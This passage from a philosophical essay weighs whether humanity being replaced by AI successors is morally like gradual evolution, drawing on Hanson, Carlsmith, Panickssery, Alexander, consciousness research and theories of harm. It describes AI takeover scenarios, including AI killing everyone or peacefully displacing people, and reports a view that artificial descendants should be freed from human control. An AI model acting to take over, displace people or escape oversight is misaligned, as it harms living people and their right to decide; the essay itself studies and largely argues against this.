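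If such a merger did happen, it would be closer to transformation than to replacement, at least to begin with, because there would still be human parents and human children. It therefore does not support the claim that AI systems without humans would be heirs like any others. It is also unclear whether the merger would be good for the human part. Rainey and Hochberg write that it may be "neither anomalous nor necessarily undesirable", since earlier mergers produced more stable and complex forms of life. Those benefits were to the merged organism as a whole, while the mitochondria lost most of their genes and came under the control of the nucleus. In the 2026 article Rainey warns that humans could end up in the same position, and that having created AI "would confer no protection".

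### An argument that may prove too much

Hanson makes his most pointed use of the comparison in a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appeared in September 2025. Hanson's *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) summarises their case as two arguments. The first is that knowing how a mind was shaped helps little in predicting what it will want in new circumstances. For example, natural selection shaped humans to eat nourishing food, and they turned out to like artificial sweeteners. Nobody can therefore predict what an AI system will want once it is far more powerful than people, and most things it could want would lead it to kill them. The second is that happy or valuable states of mind are rare among all possible states, so AI systems are unlikely to have them.

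Hanson replies that this argument proves "way too much". Selection and culture will also shape future humans, who will be more numerous and powerful than people today and will want things nobody can predict. By the same reasoning, they would be joyless killers too. Some people answer that human desires are less pliable than those of AI systems, but Hanson sees little difference because culture makes humans quite pliable. He also doubts the argument's premises, and suspects that joy is common, that training allows some prediction, and that people could keep influencing AI systems long after first building them.

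The charge would succeed if the argument used no facts that separate AI systems from future humans, but there is much more evidence about humans. Every human so far has had a similar brain and grown up as a helpless child who depended on adults, and the ancient DNA from West Eurasia suggests only modest inherited change over 10,000 years. Someone can therefore hold that selection reveals little about minds in general but a good deal about the next few hundred generations of people. Hanson suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares regard culture as minor relative to DNA, and the disagreement probably depends mainly on this point. The parallel between AI systems and future humans is strong if culture can rewrite human desires completely, but weak if biology keeps those desires within limits.

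In a discussion of Hanson's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader quoted the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who compares AI systems to dogs. Breeders select against aggression, and developers likewise favour AI systems that are friendly and harmless. This fits Hanson's hope that AI systems will resemble us, but it depends on people keeping control of the selection, as they have with dogs. An animal that escapes its breeders is no longer selected for friendliness, and the Quillette essay recommends freeing artificial descendants to choose what they will become.

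The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks Hanson's parallel has force against one argument for alarm. Yudkowsky holds that value is *fragile*, meaning that a powerful being whose goals are only slightly wrong would create a nearly worthless future. If it wanted everything humans want except variety, for example, it might repeat the single best experience for ever. *An even deeper atheism*, a sequel to Carlsmith's main reply to Hanson, points out that some of his friends would be content with such a future. If tiny differences in values ruin everything, those friends are, by Yudkowsky's reasoning, as dangerous as an alien machine. Someone who followed this reasoning to the end could trust nobody else, and perhaps not even their own future self.

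Carlsmith does not accept that conclusion. He thinks a great many people, given enormous power, would do far better than a machine that turned the universe into paperclips. This counts against the strongest claims about fragility, and it may give some hope about AI systems whose values are roughly right. How close AI systems will come to human values is a separate question. Hanson claims that developers will train AI systems to fit into the economy, and Carlsmith thinks he moves too quickly from this to the claim that they will value things similar to what humans value.

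### Whether core values have stayed the same

Hanson's case would be weaker if culture changed only the surface of human values. In a conversation that Lantz condenses and paraphrases, the AI researcher Katja Grace suggests that many human aims are means to other ends and change easily, while a core, such as experiencing happiness, has changed little. Hanson answers that people in the ancient world cared much less about happiness than people do today. Grace then suggests that an AI system could have any values at all, whereas biology limits what humans can want. Hanson replies that the variety anthropologists have found is evidence against this.

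The point about the ancient world is too simple. Aristotle made *eudaimonia*, usually translated as "happiness" or "flourishing", the highest human good, but he meant a life of excellent activity more than a pleasant feeling. As Hanson also notices, whether the value has changed depends on how broadly one describes it. Someone who loves a particular song may not mind if it is forgotten, as long as people still like hip hop. They may not mind losing hip hop as long as there is music, or losing music as long as people enjoy something else that is complex and demanding. Hanson sees no principle that tells us how broad the description should be.

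Grace answers that people have a reason to preserve what they value, even if they cannot state it exactly. She is unsure what she fundamentally cares about but fairly sure that it would be missing from a world in which a number in a ledger goes up and nothing else happens. That seems right. People can disagree about whether a future with no music but with some unknown art would be a loss, and still agree that the ledger world would be. Because the line is hard to draw, Hanson's comparison is uncertain for futures that are strange but not empty, and these may be the most likely ones.

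Hanson also says that nobody knows their own basic motives very well. People may want money in order to be liked, or want to be liked in order to make money. This is a good reason not to fix the future's values in detail now, but a poor reason to stop caring about them.

### Carlsmith's reply and the Greek test

In his main reply in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, Carlsmith grants for the sake of argument that human values would drift until future people built a world that was worthless by our standards. A person who wants the future to be good would then have a reason to influence future human values as well as AI systems. Hanson's comparison would have identified a second problem, without giving anyone a reason to stop worrying about AI.

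Hanson sees trying to align AI systems with human wishes as a kind of enslavement or mind control, and asks whether we aren't glad the ancient Greeks did not impose their values on us. Carlsmith thinks this is the wrong test, because almost any being is glad it ended up with its own values. If people accidentally created a future full of beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, those beings would be glad nobody had interfered.

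He proposes asking whether the Greeks themselves would be glad, on reflection, that they did not make our values more Greek. Aristotle defended slavery. If someone explained to him why it is wrong, and he came to agree, then preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. On this view, the Greeks did well to leave the future open because later generations saw something the Greeks could have come to see too.

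Hanson cannot easily use this answer, because he thinks reasoning did little to change values. If the Greeks would still be horrified by us after full reflection, then following their example means accepting a future that would horrify us after full reflection, and Carlsmith asks why that would be good.

He also suspects that Hanson overestimates the horror. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in another conversation that Lantz summarises, expects an average ancient Greek to approve of much of the modern world after the first shock, and of the end of slavery on reflection. Hanson responds that the Greek would probably object to things such as sexual freedom, disrespect for elders and the neglect of their gods and family lines. Mowshowitz thinks someone who worshipped Apollo for practical benefits might stop once there were none, but he expects mixed verdicts on other changes. The answer also depends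 on which Greek is asked, since a slave in Athens might already have wanted slavery to end.

Nobody can run this test, but it separates what caused a change in values from whether the people who held the old values would accept the change if they understood it. Hanson's argument tends to join these two questions. Economic pressure might have ended slavery without any help from philosophers, and Aristotle might still have approved after hearing the arguments. Value drift can therefore be harmless or even lucky. Evidence that past values drifted is not enough to show that future values will be worthless to us, which a defender of the baseline argument must show to treat human and AI futures as equivalent.

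Carlsmith concedes to Hanson that trying to control future people's values makes him uneasy, even if those values would be horrifying, and he thinks that work on aligning AI should prompt the same unease. But he finds some kinds of influence easier to defend than others. In his example, a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only paperclips, and someone diverts it to a button that will create Bill, who has moral principles. This may be wrong for other reasons, but it does not brainwash Sally, because she never exists. Carlsmith adds that current AI training methods raise more serious worries about brainwashing, because they do not simply create a finished mind from nothing.

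According to Lantz, Hanson also thinks it would be unfair to limit what our descendants can become, since we choose for ourselves who we want to be. Parents shape their children but leave them some choices, and he would treat the future the same way. But building AI successors is a choice about who will exist, and if those successors displaced humans, they would take away every choice that later human generations might have made. People who dislike controlling the future would still be controlling it if they stood aside while others built these successors.

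## How replacement by AI differs from gradual evolution

Step 3 of the baseline argument is that AI-driven change does not differ from evolutionary change in any way that matters. Calling AI systems descendants, in Hanson's broad sense, does not establish this, since a descendant can be as dangerous as a stranger. People who reject step 3 usually have one or more of five differences in mind:

- AI might kill or displace people who are alive now.
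- AI could change the world within one lifetime, while evolution needs thousands of generations.
- In evolution, each generation raises the next and resembles it. AI systems do not grow up as anyone's children.
- Evolved descendants would probably be conscious, with lives that could go well or badly for them. AI systems might not be.
- Somebody chooses to build AI, perhaps without other people's consent, while nobody chooses the course of unguided evolution.

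A story about a robot uprising can contain all five at once, so someone who finds it horrifying cannot easily tell which of them is responsible. Four imaginary cases help to separate them:

- *Slow change*: over several million years, humanity evolves into a very different species whose members are conscious and live good lives.
- *Takeover*: scientists engineer a new human species. Its members are conscious and very clever, and when they grow up they seize power and kill everyone else.
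- *Peaceful succession*: within a few decades, AI systems take over nearly all work and decisions. They harm nobody, and people keep their homes and incomes, but they have fewer and fewer children until there are no humans left.
- *Slow fading*: over several million years, humanity evolves into beings that act intelligently but feel nothing.

| Troubling feature | Slow change | Takeover | Peaceful succession | Slow fading | Verdict if nothing else mattered |
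|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living people lose their lives or their place | No | Yes | No deaths, but a loss of power | No | Takeover is bad, peaceful succession somewhat bad |
| The main change takes a lifetime or less | No | Yes | Yes | No | Takeover and peaceful succession are bad |
| Parents stop raising children much like themselves | No | Partly | Yes | No | Peaceful succession is bad, takeover partly so |
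| Successors are not conscious | No | No | Unknown | Yes | Slow fading is bad, peaceful succession may be |
| Some people choose for everybody | No | Yes | Partly | No | Takeover is bad, peaceful succession partly so |

No single difference between replacement by AI and gradual evolution counts against all three of takeover, peaceful succession and slow fading. Only the lack of consciousness counts against slow fading, and it does not count against takeover. Anyone who thinks takeover and slow fading are both terrible therefore has to care about at least two of the differences.

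### Killing and displacement

When a species evolves gradually, everyone still dies eventually, but the change doesn't make anyone die earlier. In an AI takeover that kills everyone, eight billion people lose the rest of their lives. If they had 40 years left on average, that is 320 billion years of life lost.

A defender of step 3 could reply that evolution also works partly through early deaths, which over a million years could far outnumber the people alive today. But many of these deaths would happen even if humanity stayed the same, because selection has to keep removing new harmful mutations. These deaths are a reason to improve medicine, and they don't justify causing more.

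The blogger Scott Alexander treats killing separately from the other differences in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). He imagines an alien fleet on its way to kill all humans and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than people and presumably conscious, with hopes of their own. Alexander bets that even Larry Page, who once called Elon Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital life, would want humans to use a clever trick to defeat them. Alexander's explanation is that the aliens would violate basic rights to life, liberty and property. He points out that it would be strange to call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. He would be most willing to accept replacement by AI systems that did not want to replace people by force.

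The alien case does not fully isolate the effect of killing on people's judgments, because they might side with humanity out of loyalty to their own kind. The takeover case avoids this problem because the killers are the children of the people they kill, which hardly makes the killing better.

Displacement without force is harder to judge by Alexander's standard. If AI systems earned more than people, they could buy up land and win contracts without violating anybody's rights, and people could gradually lose all influence. *Alignment and succession*, an essay against replacement, distinguishes the view that humans should not steer the future from the view that a universe in which only AI systems have experiences could be as good as ours or better. Peaceful succession would involve both a loss of human control, within decades, and the disappearance of humanity, much later. If every woman had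 one child, each generation would be half the size of the last, and the population would take 33 generations, or a little over 900 years, to fall from 8 billion to one.

Losing control to AI would affect people alive at the time, whereas in gradual evolution people hand over power only to their own children. How bad the loss would be depends on how AI systems used the power. Some people might be glad to give up running a country or a company, but nobody could be sure of getting control back.

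### Speed

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, published one measure of AI's pace in May 2026. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses data from the research non-profit METR on the longest software tasks that the best models complete 80 per cent of the time. The length of a task is the time a human expert needs for it. This length had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months with Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, included.

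This rate is measured in doublings of task length per month, while the evolutionary rates in earlier sections are measured in standard deviations of a trait per generation. These units can't be converted into each other, so it is meaningless to say that AI is improving a million times faster than humans evolve. One can compare how long two processes take to reach the same result, such as a world in which humans no longer make the important decisions, but that requires a forecast of when AI would get there.

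Extending the curve is a poor way to make such a forecast. If task length kept doubling every 4.2 months, it would double 80 times in a human generation of 28 years. A model that can do a one-hour task today could then do one that would take a person ten billion times the age of the universe. Extending the breeder's equation until it predicts men 50 metres tall is the same mistake. AISI fits a similar curve to its own cybersecurity tests and warns that the curve is neither a prediction nor a law.

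Still, advanced AI could plausibly transform society within a lifetime, which unguided evolution could not do. Whether this difference matters depends on the effects of speed. Fast change disrupts the plans of living people and leaves less time to notice and correct mistakes. But it can also be very good, as when vaccination ended smallpox within about a decade of the start of an intensified global campaign in 1967. Slow change can also lead to losses that are just as great.

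Nina Panickssery opposes replacement by AI, but in *Why I am not a successionist* she considers a case in which human evolution runs much faster without skipping any generations. Engineers would upload her and her family to a computer and simulate their lives and evolution at enormous speed, and their distant descendants would then leave the simulation and repopulate the world. She thinks this might be acceptable if there were no bugs and every simulated life were as real as her own. She insists on simulating every generation in full because she values her children for themselves, not just as a way to produce grandchildren.

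If the simulation ran through a million years in one year, each generation would last about 15 minutes by an outside clock. Life would pass at a normal pace for the people inside, but anyone who stayed outside would see a crowd of strange beings arrive within a year. Panickssery's case therefore suggests that the speed of a change matters mainly to the people who have to live through it, and that its length by the clock has no importance of its own.

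People also differ in how much change they can tolerate. One reader of Panickssery's post suggests ordering moral outlooks by their "comfortable speed". At one end are people who mainly want their friends and families to flourish in their biological bodies, and at the other are people who want to transform the universe as soon as possible. The reader says people would disagree about how much society should help those who wait for the second generation of uploading technology, how much risk pioneers may take, how much agreement there should be before anyone goes ahead, and how much control people should have over future generations. The reader also suggests dividing the reachable universe into regions for people with different preferences.

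This is useful because it turns a vague unease about pace into questions that people could negotiate. But several of the questions are really about risk and consent, and someone could want very rapid change provided nearly everyone agreed to it. Dividing up space does little for people who have to share one planet and one economy. A person who prefers slow change can refuse to use AI but cannot stop employers, armies and governments from using it, so in practice the most impatient people would set the speed for everyone else.

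### Parents, children and many small steps

Panickssery would accept humanity becoming something very different if the change were extremely gradual, with each generation descending from the previous one and having its approval, and with no moment at which anyone is replaced. She compares this to humans evolving from chimpanzees (strictly, from a common ancestor). She contrasts it with a scenario in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become highly intelligent and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet.

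Sterilising somebody against their will is a use of force, even if it happens peacefully. If the chimpanzees instead stopped having young because they enjoyed the llamas' company so much, that would still be sad for anyone who cares about chimpanzees, but it would be much less obvious that the llamas had done anything wrong.

Part of Panickssery's reason is a preference for her own kind, much like her preference for her own family. Another reason to care about continuity is that it seems to guarantee that nothing important will go missing. If every child is an acceptable heir to its parents, the distant descendants should be acceptable too. The reasoning can be set out like this:

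1. The next generation is an acceptable heir to people today.
2. If any generation is an acceptable heir, so is the one after it, because the two are almost the same.
3. So the generation living a million years from now is an acceptable heir.

This argument has the same form as the *sorites* paradox. If a million grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, then by repeated removal a single grain is also a heap. That conclusion is false, even though nobody can say which grain made the difference. Similarly, the second premise about generations can be false even if nobody can name the first unacceptable generation.

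If people's capacity for joy fell by 0.01 per cent in each generation, no parent would notice, but after a million years, or about 36,000 generations, less than 3 per cent of it would be left. Each generation's approval of the next would not prevent this loss, because parents would judge their children by standards that had drifted too. Parents near the end would have no idea what their ancestors had enjoyed.

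Panickssery wonders whether she would be willing to change her own genes one at a time until she became her own very distant descendant. She is uncertain but thinks she might, if she could seriously reflect on each step and endorse it. Changing this way would be a partial remedy, because she could remember what she was like at the start and compare. Nobody in a line of parents and children can make that comparison from memory, although books and recordings could help.

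Gradual change can lose everything of value, so being gradual is not enough to make evolution harmless. This sorites objection weakens a popular reply to the baseline argument, that evolution is harmless because it is gradual and AI is harmful because it is sudden. A gradual process needs some other justification, such as evidence that what people value would survive. The same evidence would count in favour of an AI successor if anybody had it.

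Continuity is still some evidence that our descendants will resemble us. Parents and children have similar brains and live together for years, so large differences would take many generations to build up. One reader of *Alignment and succession* nevertheless feels no closer to the humans of 10,000 years from now than to a civilisation of AI systems, and expects neither to share the reader's present values. This seems too pessimistic on biological grounds. Inherited traits change little in 10,000 years, so people then would probably still love their children, get bored and laugh, unless culture can change people as deeply as Hanson believes.

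One advantage of AI succession is that people could get to know an artificial successor before handing anything over to it, whereas nobody can meet their descendants of a million years from now. Another reader of Panickssery's post would want to get to know a successor before considering it, and thinks people might come to love such beings as much as they love their grandchildren. One risk is that developers could design AI systems to be lovable without giving them any of the qualities that make people worth loving.

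Some people hope to keep continuity by merging with AI. Alexander expects that this won't happen by default. He compares it to implanting swords or guns in people's arms, which surgeons could have done but which was a terrible idea, and merging with AI would mean rewiring the whole brain. It might also bring little advantage. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, teams of grandmasters and chess programs could beat programs alone, but the human players now add nothing. If the same happens in other fields, merged beings may no longer be able to compete with pure AI by the time the technology for merging exists.

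### Successors without consciousness

Alexander contrasts two ways AI could take over. In the optimistic one, AI systems resemble the friendly robots of science fiction. They settle the galaxy, argue about politics and make art that people might not understand any better than a caveman would understand *Ulysses*. In the pessimistic one, an AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips, leaving no consciousness or art anywhere. Most people who would welcome the first future would be appalled by the second, so the fact that our successors are artificial cannot be the whole problem.

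He thinks it would be a great loss, and perhaps a total one, if consciousness permanently disappeared from the universe. He also hopes successors would be distinct individuals. Today's AI companies run millions of copies of the same model, and it is unclear whether a society of copies would be more like a nation or a single mind. He also wants successors to have art, science and curiosity. Any system with a goal will study physics if that helps, but music may be an accidental product of the way human brains work, and strong optimisation for one goal could remove it.

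Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, are more willing to accept successors that feel nothing. They think humanity has intrinsic value and should try to survive. But if runaway climate change or an incurable virus made extinction nearly certain, they would want people to build humanoid robots to carry on what is best in humanity. Each robot could learn a particular person's memories, tastes and habits. They take the idea from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother wants a robot to imitate her sick daughter in case the girl dies.

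Lavazza and Vilaça argue that these robots could be psychologically continuous with people even without consciousness. They admit that such a world would keep only part of the present world's value. But the robots might behave morally, for example by accepting damage to help another. They might also be able to restart life from simple chemicals and guide evolution towards conscious beings like us.

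In *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, the philosopher Alexandre Erler considers whether a person could survive as an unconscious machine, or "AI zombie". On a common account of personal identity, a person survives as long as a strong enough chain of connections links their beliefs, desires, memories and other mental states. This doesn't require an unbroken stream of experience, which sleep interrupts anyway. If mental states consist only in what they do, an unconscious machine could have them, and so a person could survive as one. Such survival could even be good for the person if friendship, knowledge or the fulfilment of desires is valuable without any feeling.

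Erler thinks this is coherent but finds the assumptions doubtful. He expects few people would accept extra years of life in a condition like sleepwalking, unaware of what they were doing. They might acquire encyclopaedic knowledge or finish a great novel, but no one would ever consciously read it. He also doubts that a world of systems like AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go, would have much value if they kept improving with no conscious observer to notice. The case for creating successors would be much stronger if they were conscious.

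Erler's objection is convincing, and it applies equally to slow fading. Those descendants could come from humans in an unbroken biological line and still lead lives worth nothing to anyone. Lavazza and Vilaça's proposal also gives little support to step 3, even if it succeeds, because they compare unconscious successors with no successors at all. A defender of the baseline argument has to compare unconscious successors with evolved descendants who can enjoy their lives.

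Bostrom's Mindless Outsourcers, uploads who lose consciousness through competition, show how consciousness might slowly fade. This seems less likely for biological descendants, whose brains would develop from ours by small changes. Consciousness would tend to persist in them if it helps with something useful, such as directing attention, but this is uncertain because nobody knows exactly what consciousness is for.

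### Whether AI systems are conscious

The latest research has not settled whether AI systems could be conscious, but it has made the disagreement clearer. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, a report by researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities, sort theories of consciousness by the kind of fact they treat as decisive. It could be a system's outward behaviour, the computation it runs, the physical cause and effect among its parts, the self-maintenance typical of living things, or the interaction between a body and its surroundings. They then estimate the probability that a system is conscious as a weighted average:

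P = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃ + w₄c₄ + w₅c₅

Here w is the probability that a given level is the decisive one, and c is the probability that the system meets the requirements of theories at that level.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot has a 90 per cent chance of meeting the requirements for behaviour, 50 per cent for computation and 2 per cent for each of the other three. Two people who agree on every fact about the chatbot can still reach different overall probabilities. Someone who puts 10 per cent of their confidence in behaviour, 80 per cent in computation and 10 per cent in the other three will get 49 per cent, while someone who puts 10 per cent in computation and 90 per cent in the other three will get 7 per cent.

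Depending on their assumptions, Chandaria and colleagues get results from below 1 per cent to about 80 per cent for current large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. They stress that this shows how much the assumptions matter and is not a measured range.

Chandaria and colleagues use two examples to explain the dispute over whether software could be conscious. A computer simulation of a hurricane makes nothing wet, but a simulation of a calculator does add. If consciousness is like addition, the right software would be conscious on any machine. If it is like a hurricane and depends on the physical processes of living tissue, software could copy a person perfectly and still feel nothing.

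Other evidence leans against consciousness in language models from 2024, though not decisively. In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) combined 13 perspectives on consciousness and asked experts about up to 206 possible signs of it. They found much weaker evidence against consciousness in the 2024 models than in ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. The evidence strongly favoured consciousness in chickens.

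One leading theory, global workspace theory, holds that people become conscious of something when it enters a shared workspace that many parts of the brain can access. Mint's *The search for consciousness inside LLMs* reports that Anthropic announced in July 2026 that its researchers had found something similar in its model Claude. In one experiment, they asked the model to count to five and "introspect deeply" at the same time. Words such as "half way" and "consciousness" appeared in its internal layers but not in its answer. *The state of AI consciousness research* explains that the researchers claimed to have found only *access consciousness*, meaning that information is available for reasoning and control, and took no position on whether the model feels anything. Researchers at Eleos who reviewed the work were more cautious about the comparison with a global workspace.

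Experts are also divided about whether future AI systems will be conscious. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) cites a 2020 survey in which 82 per cent of philosophers rejected or leaned against consciousness in the AI systems of the time. About future systems, 39 per cent leaned towards consciousness and 27 per cent against. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 experts. The median expert gave a 90 per cent chance that computer systems capable of subjective experience are possible in principle and a 65 per cent chance that someone will create one by 2100. Caviola and Saad warn that people who consider digital minds likely or important may be overrepresented in their sample.

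Uncertainty about whether AI systems are conscious is another difference between replacement by AI and gradual evolution. If only conscious lives have value and there is a 30 per cent chance that a particular kind of AI system is conscious, a world of these systems would have the same expected value as the human alternative only if it would be more than three times as good should they be conscious. Few people would make an irreversible bet on those terms when waiting might bring better evidence.

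### Choice and consent

Nobody decides what unguided evolution does, but AI systems exist because particular people build them, and those people could do otherwise. They therefore have to justify the outcome, and others can ask them to stop, although human responsibility does not make a bad outcome any worse for those who suffer it. People can also try to build better successors than evolution would produce.

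Lavazza and Vilaça recognise that it would be hard to decide on a programme of replacement when people disagree. There would probably be too few robots to copy everyone, so someone would have to decide whether to include old people or convicted criminals. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest leaving such choices to a machine-learning algorithm. But somebody has to choose the algorithm's goal and data, so the problem of consent would remain.

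In the discussion of Panickssery's post, one reader guessed that people disagree so much about what should follow humanity that no outcome would please more than half of them. Another replied that a majority very probably do not want AI to replace humanity in the foreseeable future. Neither cited a survey. If the second reader is right, anyone who went ahead with replacement would be overruling most of the people affected.

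Consent is hardest to judge in a peaceful succession, where humanity dies out because couples freely choose to have few or no children. Consenting to each small decision does not amount to consenting to their total effect. Perhaps hardly any of these couples want a world without people, just as parents who each want a slightly taller son gain no advantage when other parents do the same. AI systems might also influence these choices, for example by providing companions that people prefer to human partners.

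The people whose consent to a change matters most are those already alive, who could lose something they have. They lose nothing to unguided evolution over a million years. Requiring the consent of everyone a change affects would be too strict, because no child consents to its genes, its parents or the century it is born in, whether through evolution or any other process.

### What belongs to AI as such

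Only some AI futures involve killing, and an engineered human species could kill just as many people. AI would also bring change within a lifetime only in some futures, because governments could slow its spread. Even the 900-year human decline in the peaceful succession scenario would be about a thousand times shorter than a million years of evolution, but the difference matters little if nobody suffers because of it.

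Replacing people with separate AI systems would always break the line of descent from parents to children, although uploading or merging might avoid this. We don't know whether all AI systems would lack consciousness. If consciousness depends on living tissue, every successor that runs on an ordinary computer would lack it. If the right computation is enough, only AI systems that do not perform that computation would lack it.

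Choice is the only difference that applies to every case of replacement by AI, because people have to build the first systems. It matters directly to the baseline argument, which people use to decide how to feel about building AI and whether to allow it. People may have to accept evolution, but they can still refuse replacement by AI. Step 3 is therefore false as a general claim.

A defender can fall back on the narrower claim that some possible AI successions would be no worse than slow change. This would be hard to refute without a special attachment to human beings if the successors were conscious, flourishing individuals and if living people kept their rights and willingly agreed to the change. Alexander grants something similar, but he expects that the AI systems he would be comfortable ceding the future to "won't appear by default". The narrower claim is a reason to work carefully on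 what successors would be like, but not a reason to accept whichever AI systems come first.

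## Whether a loss matters less if evolution would have brought it later

People can refuse to be replaced by AI, but a defender of the baseline argument may answer that this only delays the loss. Humans will eventually evolve into something else or die out whatever anyone decides about AI, so losing the present human form early might seem to matter little. How much an early loss matters depends on what would have happened in the meantime. IAI's *Is extinction bad*, an essay on the disappearance of species, states that the extinction of a species is inevitable but "its timing is not."

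### Death and the difference it makes

Philosophers who write about harm usually start from the *counterfactual comparative account*. In Hanna's (2015) formulation in *Harm*, an event harms someone overall if that person is better off in the closest possible world where the event does not happen. That world is an imagined history that lacks the event but otherwise differs from the real one as little as possible. The size of the harm is the difference between how well the person fares in each history.

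On what McMahan, in *Death, Killing, and War*, calls a deprivation account, death is bad to the extent that it deprives someone of a future that would have been good. If a woman dies at 25 and would otherwise have died at 85, she loses 60 years. That loss is no smaller because she would have died eventually.

The loss from AI is still E − A, where E is the value of the whole evolutionary baseline, including every generation that lives before evolution has changed people much. A defender who points out that the human form disappears in both futures is comparing only their endings.

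Killing someone is not excusable just because they would lose very little. McMahan notes that it is legally murder to kill a permanently unconscious patient for an organ, even if the patient would have died within a day or two and the organ would save someone else. He thinks killing a 40-year-old is generally as wrong as killing a 30-year-old, although the 30-year-old loses more. In his view, killing violates the respect owed to a person, whose worth does not decrease as they have fewer years left. An AI takeover that killed everyone would therefore be a terrible wrong even if humanity had little time left.

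### The cavalry officer and the second bullet

The counterfactual account has trouble when a second cause would soon have brought about the same loss. In an example of McMahan's, a soldier named Ivan shoots and kills a young cavalry officer in the charge of the Light Brigade. Another soldier, Boris, also had the officer in his sights and would have killed him a few seconds later. If Ivan had missed, the officer would have lived only a few seconds longer, so the account implies that his death was hardly a misfortune, which almost nobody believes.

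McMahan's solution is to imagine that the whole chain of causes leading to the death was absent, not just the last one. Without the Crimean War, neither Ivan nor Boris would have fired, and the officer might have lived to old age. The result is different when the two causes are independent. Joe, who is 29, is killed by a bus, and the autopsy reveals a disease that would have killed him within two months. He would still have had the disease without the accident, so McMahan concludes that the accident deprived Joe of two months at most, and that his greater misfortune, having no future beyond the age of 30, is due to the accident and the disease together.

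Evolution resembles Joe's disease more than Boris's bullet, because it would continue whether or not anyone had developed AI. This helps the defender a little, since losses that evolution would have caused anyway do not count against AI. But the disease would have killed Joe in two months, while evolution might need a million years, more than three times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed. The officer's case is closer to that of a company that releases a dangerous AI system because a rival was about to release a similar one. Both releases come from the same race, and on McMahan's approach the company cannot use the rival's plans to discount the damage.

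Neil Feit proposes instead that events can jointly harm someone who would have been better off had none of them happened. On this view the two threats to the officer harm him together, although neither makes much difference alone. Critics reply with the case of a basketball coach who loses his temper and chokes a philosopher. The coach has been taking anger management classes, and without them he would have torn the man's arms off. On the simple account the choking does no harm, because the alternative was worse, and there is no second attack that could harm the man jointly with it. Feit counts the coach's rage as the second event. But without the rage there would have been no attack, so the rage by itself counts as the harmful event, and the choking is not part of it. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2022), in *Plural harm*, argue that Feit's account and a later variant both fail, and they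 doubt that any appeal to joint harm can solve the problem.

There may also be no fact about what would have happened. Peet and Pitcovski (2022), in *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value*, argue that if physical processes involve real chance, the usual way of evaluating such claims makes the value of any event indeterminate, anywhere from terribly harmful to highly beneficial. To avoid this, they think, its defenders need a theory that lets them ignore freak outcomes. LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) presents Adam Wingårdh's broader objection that in most ordinary cases of harm, it is neither true nor false that the victim would have been better off otherwise.

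If these objections work for a single broken leg, they apply even more to a million years of human history. One way to handle them is to weight each good that a person might have had by its probability, as McMahan suggests. We can estimate humanity's loss in the same way, without knowing which future would have occurred.

### How much human life is at stake

We first need to estimate how long humanity would last. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) limits the plausible risk of natural extinction using the survival of *Homo sapiens* for at least 200,000 years. If the chance of extinction from natural causes is a constant μ per year, the probability of surviving t years is e^(−μt). At a risk of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in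 87,000, the chance is one in ten, so a higher risk is unlikely but not impossible. If the record starts with the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, the one-in-ten bound falls to 1 in 870,000.

This calculation raises the same worry as Bostrom's example of a million planets, that only survivors can look back on their record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that if the risk had been very high, most of the few lineages that survived to develop science would have done so quickly, and so would have a short past to look back on. In their simplest model, allowing for the bias less than doubles the bounds. The bias could be severe only if developing science took a nearly fixed amount of time, which they find implausible. Their bounds are also consistent with how long other species in the human family lasted, typically between 600,000 and a million years.

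The bounds on natural extinction risk do not cover dangers that people create. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and one in two. If one nuclear war in a thousand would kill everyone, the risk of extinction that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the highest natural bound. The evolutionary baseline is a future without advanced AI but with nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, so it could be much shorter than the natural record suggests.

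Now suppose that 100 million babies are born every year, enough to sustain about 8 billion people who live to 80. If this continues for a million years, there will be 10^14 more human lives, or 100 trillion. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, give the same figure for a humanity that stays on Earth, using 10 billion lives per century for 10,000 centuries. The total is smaller if humanity might die out at any time:

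| Constant risk of extinction per year | Average time left | Average number of future births |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 870,000 | 870,000 years | 87 trillion |
| 1 in 87,000 | 87,000 years | 8.7 trillion |
| 1 in 14,000 | 14,000 years | 1.4 trillion |
| 1 in 1,000 (an invented figure that allows for human-made dangers) | 1,000 years | 100 billion |

Even the figure in the last row is more than twelve times today's population. But all four rows depend on births staying at 100 million a year. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that some writers expect the population to decline indefinitely after about 2100, because richer societies have fewer children. If each generation were three quarters the size of the one before, there would be only about 11 billion more births, however low the risk of extinction. A note in Wilkinson's *How to neglect the long term* mentions an ongoing dispute about whether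 we should expect a very large number of future people. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that a habitable Earth does not show that we should, but Wilkinson finds Richard Chappell's reply persuasive.

The calculation also assumes that AI would end human births completely and soon. If a billion people went on living alongside AI systems, seven eighths of the future births would be lost, and the remaining people might live well or badly. Most importantly, the calculation assumes that a life that never begins is a loss.

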